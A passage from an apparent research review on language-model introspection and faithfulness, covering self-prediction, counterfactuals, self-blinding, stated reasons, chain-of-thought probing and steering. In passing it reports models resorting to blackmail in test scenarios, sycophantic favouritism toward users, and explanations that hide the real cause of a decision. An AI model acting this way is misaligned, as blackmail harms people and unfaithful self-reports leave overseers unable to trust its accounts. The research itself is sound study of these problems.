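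Before special training, the models did about as well as someone who always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent on sets of prompts not used in this training.

This rise could have come from learning facts about GPT-4o that any other model could learn from the same examples. Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the first model's behaviour, with equally many examples, and compared the two. The difference is the self-prediction advantage:

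self-prediction advantage = accuracy of A at predicting A − accuracy of B at predicting A

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, about 17 points more often than GPT-4o predicted it (31.8 per cent), although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4 per cent of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6 per cent of the time. More examples helped GPT-4o little, and its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent. The older GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point in predicting itself.

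In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about hypothetical behaviour. Where GPT-4o's responses had changed, its predictions matched the new responses 35.4 per cent of the time and the old ones 21.7 per cent of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about itself would have kept predicting its old behaviour.

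Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Some layers of the network would compute that the sentence continues with "Fuji", and later layers would pick out the second letter. The model would then be repeating part of the computation behind its response when it answers a question about that response, so its report and its decision would partly share a source. Binder and colleagues did not examine the activations, so this mechanism remains a guess.

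The guess fits the failures quite well. A forward pass may be able to work out a word or two, but probably not a whole film review. The models could not beat the baseline when predicting the sentiment of a review they would write, and they also failed to predict the name of a story's main character or the length of a response. The training did not carry over consistently to other kinds of self-knowledge, and it did not help a model coordinate with copies of itself.

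In another test, the models predicted their own behaviour well but had no advantage over outsiders. Binder and colleagues asked whether a model would change its answer if the user replied "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 per cent accuracy, against a baseline of 50 per cent, but GPT-4o, after learning from examples, predicted it about Llama with 76.5 per cent accuracy. People who ask a model about itself are more likely to care whether it gives in to pressure than what the second letter of its response would be.

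If a model predicts a moral verdict by simulating it, a one-word verdict is short enough to simulate. But even a perfect prediction of the verdict would not include the reasons for it.

### Near-copies as outsiders

GPT-4o is a separate model from Llama, and it also tends to complete text differently. If Llama would write "Fuji" after "Mount", then "Fuji" is also the word that comes up when Llama is asked for the second letter of the word it would write. GPT-4o might itself have written "Everest", and would have to learn not to base its prediction on that word. A near-copy of Llama would tend to write the same words as Llama and might predict Llama just as well as Llama does. Binder and colleagues did not include such a model.

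*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) bases its test on such near-copies. It covers 21 openly available models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo 2 that differ only in the random numbers from which training started. None of the models had been trained to predict itself.

The test used pairs of sentences that are almost the same, only one of which is grammatical, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Song and colleagues measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities the model gives to the two sentences:

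ΔDirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

For the other measure, ΔMeta, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. Then, for every pairing of models A and B, including each model with itself, they checked how well A's answers agreed with the probabilities B assigned to the sentences. If A had privileged access, its answers should agree better with its own probabilities than with those of a near-copy.

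Song and colleagues found that the more alike two models were, the better one's answers agreed with the other's probabilities. Once they accounted for this similarity, a model's answers agreed with its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict. They found the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text, even for strings of random words, where there was no correct answer that could have made the models agree.

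These results do not refute Binder and colleagues, who gave their models special training and a different task. The grammar experiment also made an advantage hard to detect, because the correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities never exceeded 0.25. Song and colleagues acknowledge that larger or closed models might do better. But they identified an explanation for the self-prediction advantage that Binder and colleagues had not ruled out.

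If Llama predicts its response by running through the process that would produce it, the prediction is informative about that process, even if a near-copy of Llama could predict the response equally well. A more serious problem is that the two measures agreed only weakly about individual sentences, though most of the models judged grammar accurately by both. Song and colleagues infer that a model uses different knowledge to answer questions about language than to produce it. A model might likewise use different knowledge to describe a situation than to judge it.

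### What newer models get wrong about themselves

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested 18 models on a wider range of questions about their own behaviour in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*. They count a model as successful whenever its reply matches what it does, whether it used privileged access or general knowledge of language models. They score each model against a simple rule based only on how often each outcome occurs. If added text changes a model's answer in 5 per cent of cases, the model can be right 95 per cent of the time by always replying that its answer will stay the same. Its skill is still zero, because the simple rule is right just as often.

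Most models had some skill, but even strong ones made obvious mistakes. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly solved a school maths problem. When Zeng and colleagues added a short misleading statement to it, GPT-5.5 gave a particular wrong answer in nine of ten trials, and Gemini gave the same answer in all ten. When asked separately, both models replied that the statement would not change their answer.

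In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to write a short program to find the largest number in a list, and it used a loop in two of five attempts. When the prompt also requested helper variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it used a loop in all five attempts. Asked whether this request would make a difference, the model replied that it would probably still call the built-in function max and just create the extra variables. This imagined scenario plausibly describes what a sensible programmer would do, but it is wrong about what Opus 4.7 does.

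Zeng and colleagues also trained three smaller models by rewarding accurate replies about their own behaviour, and all three improved. They then compared trained models on one another's behaviour to see whether the improvement depended on privileged access. Alibaba's Qwen predicted Llama better than Llama did. Between Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, however, the models had an advantage on their own behaviour when estimating how often a change to the prompt would alter the answer. Zeng and colleagues concluded that success depends on a model's general ability at least as much as on whether the behaviour is its own. Their trained models may simply have become better at guessing how language models behave.

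### The smallest change that would alter a decision

In these tests, the researcher supplies the hypothetical case. Researchers can also ask a model to invent one by describing how a situation would have to differ for its decision to change. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses this request to test how precisely models can identify where their decisions change.

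Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 is at high risk of heart disease. When asked what would have changed its judgment, the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. A researcher then starts a new conversation and describes the same patient with a blood pressure of 110. If the model answers "low risk", its counterfactual is valid.

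A valid counterfactual may still mislead. If the model actually switches to "low risk" at 128, then 128 is the minimal counterfactual, and the reply of 110 overshoots it by 18. Someone who relied on that reply would think the man's blood pressure had to fall much further than it does. A reply of 130 would have been closer to 128 but invalid, because the model still predicts high risk at 130.

Mayne and colleagues measured the overshoot of valid counterfactuals as an excess distance:

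excess distance = d(x, x′) − d(x, x*)

x is the original case, x′ is the model's counterfactual, and x* is the nearest case in which the model decides differently. The distance d takes all the features of a case into account and ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is the distance between opposite extremes of the data. To find x*, the researchers had to know the model's decision for every possible case, so they built small artificial datasets. One contained 1,920 combinations of age and education, and the model had to predict from each combination whether the person earned more than $50,000.

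When asked only for a counterfactual, the seven models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was usually far from minimal. OpenAI's o3 gave only valid counterfactuals on the income, house price and heart disease data, with average excess distances of 0.16, 0.42 and 0.50 respectively. When the researchers asked for the smallest possible change, average validity on the income data fell from 97 to 36 per cent. The valid counterfactuals were much closer to minimal, but most of the changes were too small to alter the decision.

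A minimal counterfactual is valid by definition, so the two goals do not inherently conflict. The trade-off appears because the models can identify the direction in which to change a case but not how far to change it. A model that can predict only that bigger houses cost more can make a counterfactual almost certain to be valid by proposing an enormous house. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it proposed the largest in the dataset, with four floors and 10,000 square feet, 46 per cent of the time. A request for a small change rules out this option, so the model has to estimate where its decision switches. The models' estimates were mostly too close to the original case.

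The researchers checked whether the models failed because they couldn't compare distances or because their decisions were too unstable to predict. Weaker models sometimes struggled to compare distances, but o3 did so perfectly in a separate test and still failed. The decisions were also stable enough to predict. When the researchers reworded the income question for Llama 3.3 70B in 50 ways, 91 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under every wording.

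A third explanation is that the models did not try to predict their own decisions. The researchers found no explicit attempt to do so in 30 pieces of written reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 70B, which often treated the decision as another system's. But instructing the model to predict its own decision on each candidate raised validity on the house prices only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

The same problem could affect a moral judgement. If a model is asked what would make it disapprove of laying the baby on the floor, it might suggest laying the baby on a motorway instead. That counterfactual is almost certainly valid, but it is consistent with nearly any view about when it is acceptable to lay a baby on the floor. A cold kitchen floor would be a more specific answer, but the pattern in these experiments suggests that such answers would often be wrong.

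### Imagining not knowing something

Sometimes a person wants a decision that ignores a particular fact, such as an applicant's race. People find it hard to work out what they would have thought if they had not known something, and experiments on hindsight show that they still find it hard when they try to correct for what they know. Researchers can find out what a language model would have decided without the fact by giving a fresh copy the same case with the fact removed.

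In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1 on 65 situations that require a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. They varied the person's race and gender to make 520 versions, and wrote another version of each situation that mentioned neither. They measured each response by the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", so a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

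The table gives the average distance between a model's response when it knew the person's race and gender and the response of a fresh copy that did not.

| Added instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a rewritten version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

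Every instruction moved the models further from the decision they would have made in real ignorance. The direct request to imagine ignorance had the worst effect, making both models much more likely to answer "yes", especially when the fresh copy would have answered "no". Rewriting the original in the same conversation did not help either, because the original was still in the context and could affect everything the model computed afterwards.

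Part of the distance may come from the instructions themselves, since the fresh copy received none and added text can change a model's confidence for reasons unrelated to race or gender. A useful control would have been a copy that received the same instruction with a case that mentioned neither. Still, a model that followed the instruction to answer as if it did not know the person's race or gender would have given the same response as the fresh copy, and the model came no closer to that response.

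The instructions reduced some of the bias in how different groups were treated on average, but fairer averages can hide bad simulations of individual decisions. In a situation about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 slightly favoured men by default. When it answered as if it did not know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by a larger margin. A model that was really ignoring gender would have treated the applicants alike.

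Christian and Mazor then let the models consult a fresh copy of themselves. When given the answer of a correctly blinded copy, the models mostly followed it, and their responses came closer to those they gave when they really lacked the information than under any instruction alone. Christian and Mazor ran a similar test with 60 disputes between the user and another person. GPT-4.1 tended to side with the user. It followed the blinded copy's judgement in 83 per cent of cases when that judgement favoured the user, and in 76 per cent when it did not. Christian and Mazor describe this as knowing favouritism, since the model had the unbiased answer in front of it. They may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the model weighed the copy's answer together with an existing preference for the user.

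### The reason a model names and the reason that fits its choices

The scenarios a model describes usually include apparent reasons, such as a parent's caring motive, as well as predictions. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested stated reasons in a simpler setting, where they could estimate the model's actual reasons from many choices.

Freedman and Toni tested GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high for efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. Each option was better in at least one respect. After choosing, the model named the attribute that mattered most.

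To find the attribute that best explained a choice, they fitted a regression to each model's decisions on 400 other problems. It gives each attribute f a weight β and predicts the probability p of choosing option A:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f

The difference d is A's rating minus B's, counting low as −1, medium as 0 and high as 1. Suppose drug A has high safety and drug B has low safety, so d is 2 for safety. A is also one level better on durability and one level worse on efficacy, and the two are equal on adherence. If the fitted weights are 0.8 for safety, 0.5 for durability and 1.5 for efficacy, multiplying each weight by d gives contributions of 1.6, 0.5 and −1.5. These sum to 0.6, so if we ignore β₀, the regression predicts that the model will choose A, mainly for its safety. If the model chooses A but gives durability as its reason, that reason does not match the regression,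 in which safety contributes most to the choice.

The regressions predicted 80.4 per cent of choices on new problems, so the models were weighing the attributes fairly consistently. The attribute a model named matched the one from the fitted regression 61.0 per cent of the time. The models almost never named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of the packaging, so they were not choosing attributes at random.

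The figure of 61 per cent somewhat understates how well the stated reasons match the model's choices. In about a fifth of cases, the regression predicts the wrong option. The fitted attribute then supports the option that the model rejected, so a stated reason that favours the model's actual choice can hardly match it. Without those cases, agreement is probably nearer to three quarters. Many of the remaining mismatches were close calls, where two attributes contributed almost equally. Freedman and Toni compared the stated attribute with the one that best explained the model's actual choice. The two differed in 42 per cent of the closest quarter of cases but in only 11 per cent of the clearest quarter. However, some of the agreement could be due to chance, because at most three attributes can favour the chosen option, and a model that picked one of those at random would often match.

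In 314 cases where the named and fitted attributes differed, Freedman and Toni tested which mattered more by removing one or the other from both options. Removing the fitted attribute changed the model's choice 59 per cent of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36 per cent. This supports the regression over the model's own account. It also suggests that the named attribute often had some influence, and that the model was usually overstating the importance of a real consideration.

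### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

An explanation can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether a model's explanations help an observer predict its behaviour on similar cases. They call an explanation faithful if it conveys how the model decides, and they reason that a faithful explanation should make these predictions easier.

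In one of their tasks, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains its judgement. A second model, the predictor, sees the patient and the judgement, and has to predict how the first model will judge another patient who differs in one or two respects. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. Mayne and colleagues averaged the accuracy of five predictors and calculated the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

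NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70 per cent of the time without explanations and 79 per cent with them, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30 per cent. An NSG of 100 per cent would mean that the explanations made the model perfectly predictable, and a negative NSG would mean that they made the predictions less accurate.

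Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. On average, every model's explanations raised accuracy, with gains of about 4 to 11 percentage points and an NSG between 11 and 37 per cent.

The researchers also tested whether another model's explanations would work as well. They replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The original explanations gave a higher NSG in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, NSG was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with the replacements, so explanations from models with no access to the decision provided about nine tenths of the predictive value. Mayne and colleagues take the rest as evidence of privileged access. They could be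 right, but the replacements all came from other families, and a near-copy of the original model, of the kind Song and colleagues used, might have closed the gap.

Between about 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. Frontier models were mostly in the lower half of this range. In one example, a car can continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that one should not take active measures when the numbers on both sides are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although its stated principle implied that it would continue.

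Each model answered each question only once, so this example alone does not prove that gender determined the answer. If GPT-5.2 was close to indifferent, its answer might have changed by chance. But Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, and when the researchers asked two other models the same questions repeatedly, randomness accounted for only a minority of the remaining prediction errors.

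### Why models pass some of these tests and fail others

The results of the papers on counterfactuals and explanations, both with Harry Mayne as first author, are compatible even though they seem to disagree. Both papers include judgements about heart disease and income, but they test different things. A counterfactual is minimal only if the model finds the exact point at which its decision changes. An explanation can raise NSG without identifying that point. For example, mentioning that age counted against one patient helps a predictor anticipate the model's decision about an older patient, even if the model can't identify the age at which its decision would change.

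We would expect outsiders to have this general kind of knowledge too. Any competent model can work out that age is relevant to heart disease. This explains why outsiders' explanations were nearly as helpful as a model's own, and why GPT-4o could predict whether Llama would give in to pressure. Nisbett and Wilson gave a similar account of people. A model's reports may be right mainly because its decisions usually follow considerations that are common knowledge, which it has learned from the same texts as everyone else.

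If models draw on general knowledge to explain their decisions, their reports should be least reliable where something unusual affects the decision. Opus 4.7 did not predict that the names of some variables would make it write loops, just as the shoppers did not think that position could affect their choice of stockings. General knowledge would suggest GPT-5.2's principle about active measures as the reason to let a car continue, even if the pedestrians' sex had determined the choice, because only the principle is a respectable reason. Explanations helped least in ethics, where NSG averaged 6 per cent on dilemmas about cars and pedestrians, compared with 43 per cent on judgements about diabetes. This is discouraging for stated scenarios, which typically explain moral verdicts through motives and norms that sound respectable.

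But general knowledge cannot explain why Llama learned to predict the second letter of Llama's next word much better than GPT-4o did. Training can apparently connect a model's reports to its own way of responding, at least when the response is very short. There is less sign of such a connection when models give reasons, but some experiments test for one more directly by training models on explanations of their decisions, or by planting a concept in their activations and asking about it.

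## Placing the scenario before the answer

In most of the tests so far, the model described its decision in a separate run or after it had chosen, so the description could not have influenced the choice. A scenario placed in the context before the model decides can influence the choice. Researchers can measure how much by deleting the scenario, editing a detail or replacing the whole text, and then checking whether the answer changes.

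### DREAM's scenarios and Macaw's answers

Macaw's developers trained it to accept background information along with a question. Gu and colleagues gave Macaw the scenarios DREAM had generated as background, and compared its answers with those it gave to the question alone. They also tried to supply the same knowledge by training Macaw further on DREAM's 78,000 examples. The table gives the percentages of correct answers reported in the revised version of their paper.

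| Questions | Macaw alone | With DREAM's scenario | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | 68.08 | 70.91 | 63.63 |
| ETHICS, hard subset | 63.95 | 66.04 | 62.31 |
| CODAH | 83.00 | 83.72 | 76.80 |
| Social IQA | 64.84 | 69.06 | 62.99 |

The scenarios raised Macaw's accuracy on every set of questions, though by less than a point on CODAH, while further training on DREAM's examples lowered it on every set. Gu and colleagues infer that a description of the particular situation helps more than general practice with norms and motives. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of the training, because DREAM's examples teach a model to write sentences, whereas Macaw had to choose between options. Gu and colleagues tried to correct for this with 32 practice questions from each dataset, which may not have been enough.

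These gains understate how much the scenarios influenced Macaw, because corrected answers and new errors cancel out when accuracy is calculated. In the sample of 400 questions whose scenarios crowdworkers had rated, 37 answers went from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. The scenarios therefore helped change at least 68 answers, but accuracy rose by only 1.5 percentage points (six answers).

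One of the spoiled answers concerned the sentence "I charged the father for surgery that I did perform", which ETHICS labels "not wrong". Macaw gave that answer when it had only the sentence. It answered "wrong" when it also had DREAM's scenario, which included a norm and a consequence that treated the father as overcharged. Nothing in the sentence suggests overcharging, but this invented detail is probably why Macaw's answer changed. A researcher could check by removing only the overcharging from the scenario.

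Another 59 answers stayed wrong, including the one about the baby on the floor. Crowdworkers had rated these scenarios 64 per cent accurate and 66 per cent consistent, so Gu and colleagues conclude that Macaw is imperfect at using relevant information. That is probably true, but the workers found only 32 per cent of the scenarios' content useful, compared with about 40 per cent for DREAM's scenarios in general, so in some cases Macaw may have had little to use.

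### What the gain says about Macaw's own picture

Another model wrote the scenarios, so they may have helped by adding information rather than by matching a scenario Macaw had already formed. If Macaw had already been using the same details, supplying them should have made little difference. The gain is therefore weak evidence that Macaw wasn't already using them. Macaw may still have had some of the information but used it only once it was written down, and the accuracy figures can't rule this out.

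The results for weaker models suggest that DREAM's scenarios already contained much of the judgment. On ETHICS, a smaller version of Macaw rose from 57.71 to 68.47 per cent with the scenarios, and a related model, UnifiedQA-large, rose from 57.68 to 69.16 per cent. The scenarios reduced both models' gap to the full-size Macaw from more than ten points to about two. A norm such as "It's good to take care of your baby" is close to a verdict, so a model could answer many questions correctly by copying DREAM's approval or disapproval. In a brief further test, Gu and colleagues judged each situation by looking up similar ones whose labels they knew. Adding the scenario to the text they compared improved accuracy on ETHICS by 17 per cent, although this method doesn't involve imagining a scene.

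Social IQA includes questions such as what someone will want to do next, and a sentence about motives may come close to stating the answer. Adding all four sentences of the scenario raised Macaw's accuracy from 64.84 per cent to 69.06. Adding any one of them raised it to between 67.40 and 67.90, which is more than half of that gain. Macaw may have combined the sentences into a scene, but it could have done nearly as well by using a clue from one of them.

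*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) shows that a stated answer can strongly outweigh the text before it. Garcia gave models worked solutions to school maths problems in which every step was correct but the last line stated a wrong answer. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters gave that wrong answer in 63 to 100 per cent of cases, while a model with 32 billion did so in about 1 per cent. In another test, errors in the last third of a solution reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-3B by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first removed the line stating the answer, the same kind of errors reduced accuracy by only 4 points. A researcher who saw only the larger drop might have concluded that the model relied heavily on the last steps of the calculation, when it was mostly copying the answer.

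### When a model writes its own reasoning

Most current models can write out their own reasoning, or chain of thought, and then give an answer. Developers train reasoning models specifically to do this, rewarding them when the final answer is right. Unlike DREAM, such a model has the question in front of it while it writes, so it can describe the aspects of the situation that matter for its decision. Using the notation from earlier, with E for the written reasoning, there are now two routes to the answer:

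S + Q → E → A

S + Q → A

The model may work out its answer by writing E, or it may do so directly from the situation and write E to fit the answer. Both processes can contribute to the same answer.

To see which route matters, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, changed the reasoning of five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of their four tasks used Social Chemistry, the collection DREAM learned its norms from, and asked whether an action such as "telling on people" is appropriate. They used 50 correct answers for each model and task. They first replaced the reasoning with three dots and asked for the answer again. Then they had GPT-5 make small changes to the original reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it, which avoids the problem that Garcia found. The table gives the range across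 the five models.

| Task | Accuracy with reasoning minus accuracy without | Answers changed when reasoning was removed | Answers changed when reasoning was misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | −10 to +12 points | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Logical deduction | 0 to +24 points | 0–20% | 18–40% |
| Social Chemistry | −1 to +3 points | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | +7 to +11 points | 10–52% | 16–54% |

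The anachronism results show why removing a text and replacing it are different tests. The models seldom needed their reasoning to spot an anachronism such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima, but when given misleading reasoning, they usually followed it. So a large effect from a misleading scenario doesn't show that the model's own scenario produced its original answer. On Social Chemistry, the task closest to the baby on the floor, the written reasons made almost no difference to accuracy, and removing them changed at most one answer in 50.

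The removal figures for logical deduction look too low. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 83.2 per cent of the time with reasoning and 72.4 per cent without, so removing the reasoning should have changed at least 13 per cent of its correct answers, but it changed none of the 50. The likely cause, as Cox and colleagues point out, is that the worked examples in the removal test's prompt still included reasoning, which may have helped the model, whereas the accuracy test removed reasoning from the examples too. The accuracy figures are probably the better guide to whether a model needs to write out its steps.

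### Decisions encoded before the reasoning

If a model gives the same answer without its reasoning, it may have settled on that answer before it started writing. Cox and colleagues trained probes to predict a model's answer from its activations at the last position before the reasoning began. They scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random case where the model will answer "yes" than to a random case where it will answer "no". Guessing gives 0.5. On Social Chemistry, the probes scored at least 0.99 for every model. On logical deduction, where most of the models did better when they wrote out their steps, the probes scored between 0.69 and 0.88.

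In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a decision closer to everyday use. Their models had to decide whether to call a tool (an outside program such as a weather service) or reply without one. The main experiments used two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Before the models wrote any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. The AUC dropped soon after the reasoning started and was close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction at the start matched its prediction at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

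This does not yet show that the model had already decided. Some questions in When2Call come with no tools, so a probe could do well on them by detecting an empty list. Other prompts may contain similarly obvious cues that a tool call is likely. Comparing the probe with a text-only classifier would help show whether it detects more than these cues. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports such a comparison for models that choose between acting and abstaining. Three quarters of the way through the reasoning, probes predicted the choice no better than the text alone, with an AUC of 0.64 to 0.68. At the end they reached 0.976, which suggests that the decision formed late in that task.

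Esakkiraja and colleagues therefore tested whether the early signal also affects the decision. They took the average activations before the reasoning for cases where the model went on to call a tool, and subtracted the average for the other cases. They then used a technique called steering, adding this difference to the activations or subtracting it while the model read the prompt and wrote its response. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the decision. Each figure is based on 100 new cases.

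| Model and benchmark | Tool call prevented | Tool call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call, reasoning switched off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL, reasoning switched off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a difference taken from an unrelated true-or-false task never reversed a decision, so the effect was not just general disruption.

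The reasoning usually changed along with the decision. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark" when its only tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it could not play music. When Esakkiraja and colleagues steered it towards a tool call, it again noted that the tool only changed the volume, but then concluded that it should set the volume to 100. In another case, they steered it away from a tool call that would have found a hair salon in Pleasanton. The model wrote almost three times as much, treated the lack of a state as a problem, and asked for more details.

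Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified these changes. They assigned the same category to 58 of the tool calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. They classified 53 of those as cases where Qwen3-4B had mainly invented facts, default settings or user wishes to support the call.

Cox and colleagues saw the same behaviour in moral judgements. Qwen 2.5-1.5B originally judged that telling on people was inappropriate. After the researchers steered it, the model called the practice whistleblowing, praised it for protecting others, and judged it appropriate. Someone who read only this response would take the praise as the reason for the verdict, even though the researchers had directly pushed the model towards that verdict.

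So a model can write a plausible case for a decision that something else has pushed it towards, but this doesn't show that its reasoning normally comes about that way. Both groups kept steering while the model wrote, including when it produced its answer, so they did not show that its initial state alone fixed the outcome. Steering reversed fewer decisions in the rows with reasoning switched off, which counts against the idea that the written text has no effect on the answer. The text may have carried part of the effect of steering to the answer, or a longer response may have given the steering more time to work.

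Steering also left many decisions unchanged, and Cox and colleagues found that it had a negligible effect on GPT-OSS-20B, the only reasoning model they tested. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write, because training rewards these models for reasoning that leads to the right answer.

The high scores near the end of the reasoning are even weaker evidence of a settled decision, since a probe may be detecting a word that the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), Han, Kim and Jeon tested probes just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate answer. The probes identified that candidate 97 per cent of the time but the model's eventual answer only 22 per cent of the time, close to chance. The problem is not universal, since the eventual answer was easier to detect with a different model, task and type of probe. It is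 also less of a concern before the reasoning starts, when the model is not yet about to write its answer.

### Where the written steps matter

Some tasks are hard to do without writing down intermediate results. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave models lists of facts about made-up names and asked them to follow a chain of two to six links, writing down the name they reached at each step. The researchers then replaced one of those names with another and let the model continue. They knew where the new name would lead, so they could check whether the model reached that particular answer, a stricter test than checking whether its answer changed. Qwen3-4B reached the predicted answer in 88.2 per cent of 873 trials.

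Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the written name with those from a run where the model had written the other name. This produced the predicted answer 76.9 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent when they changed activations at a random place. They conclude that editing the text overstates how far the model relies on its steps. They may be right, but replacing activations could also miss some of the reliance, because it changed only one layer directly and the original name could still affect later words through earlier layers. Even replacing the activations for the underlying fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83 per cent of the time. By either measure, Qwen3-4B mostly used what it had written. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B did so less, and its rate in the activation test fell from 68 per cent with two links to 30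 per cent with six.

Even when a model needs to reason in writing, it may not need everything it writes. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that reasoning models often move from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they stop writing. Stopping them at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent and had little effect on accuracy. Deleting an important step can make it look unimportant. According to *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), deleting or altering a single step rarely matters, probably because the model can recover the same information from the other steps. If a scenario mentions a caring parent twice, we can't learn much about whether the model used that motive by deleting one mention.

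Moral verdicts seem to depend less on written reasoning than these lookup problems do, at least when the reasoning is short. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Madur gave 100 moral situations to five recent models with reasoning mode on, and with it off or at its lowest setting. The verdict changed in 1 per cent of situations for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9 per cent for Qwen3.5. Some of these changes may be chance, since verdicts varied in up to 7 per cent of situations when Madur repeated the question in the same mode. The models more often changed the ethical theory they named as the basis for their verdict, in 9 to 19 per cent of situations. Claude's reasoning averaged only 33 tokens (words or pieces of words), so longer reasoning might have had more effect.

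### A real cause and an incomplete account

Deleting, editing or replacing a scenario can show that it affects a decision, but not that it mentions everything else that affects the decision, or that its most striking sentence matters most. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied both problems by having models write the rest of their reasoning many times from the same point. When a sentence is deleted, a model may write the same idea again a few sentences later. Their method also deals with this problem, because they measured a sentence's effect only when its content had disappeared from the rest of the reasoning as well.

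The researchers applied this method to scenarios in which models sometimes resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether a model did so, although a reader would naturally take them for the motive. The researchers also studied hints that affected the model's answer but that the model never mentioned in its reasoning. Such a hint gradually changed what the model wrote, and its influence persisted in the text after the hint was removed. The written reasoning was therefore a cause of the answer, but an incomplete explanation of it because it left out the hint.

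The same could happen with the baby on the floor. Suppose the user adds that he would never put a child down there himself, and the model, influenced by this remark, describes a careless parent and answers "wrong". Deleting the description or changing "careless" to "tired" might well change the answer. Both tests would show that the scenario mattered, but neither would show that the model made the parent careless because of the user's remark.

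## What a model's activations show about the situation it is reading

A model has already computed activations for every word of the situation by the time it starts to describe the parent and the baby. Researchers can probe those activations without asking the model anything, so the result doesn't depend on how well the model describes things. Probes can predict a decision before a model writes any reasoning. Researchers can also use them to look for the facts of a situation, such as who has what, who lives where and what a character believes.

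### Beakers, board games and boxes

In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) tested T5, the network underlying Macaw, and a similar network, BART, on short texts about beakers of coloured liquid. A text might begin by listing the contents of each beaker, including 4 units of blue in the third, and later give the instruction to drain 2 units from that beaker. No sentence states that 2 units of blue remain.

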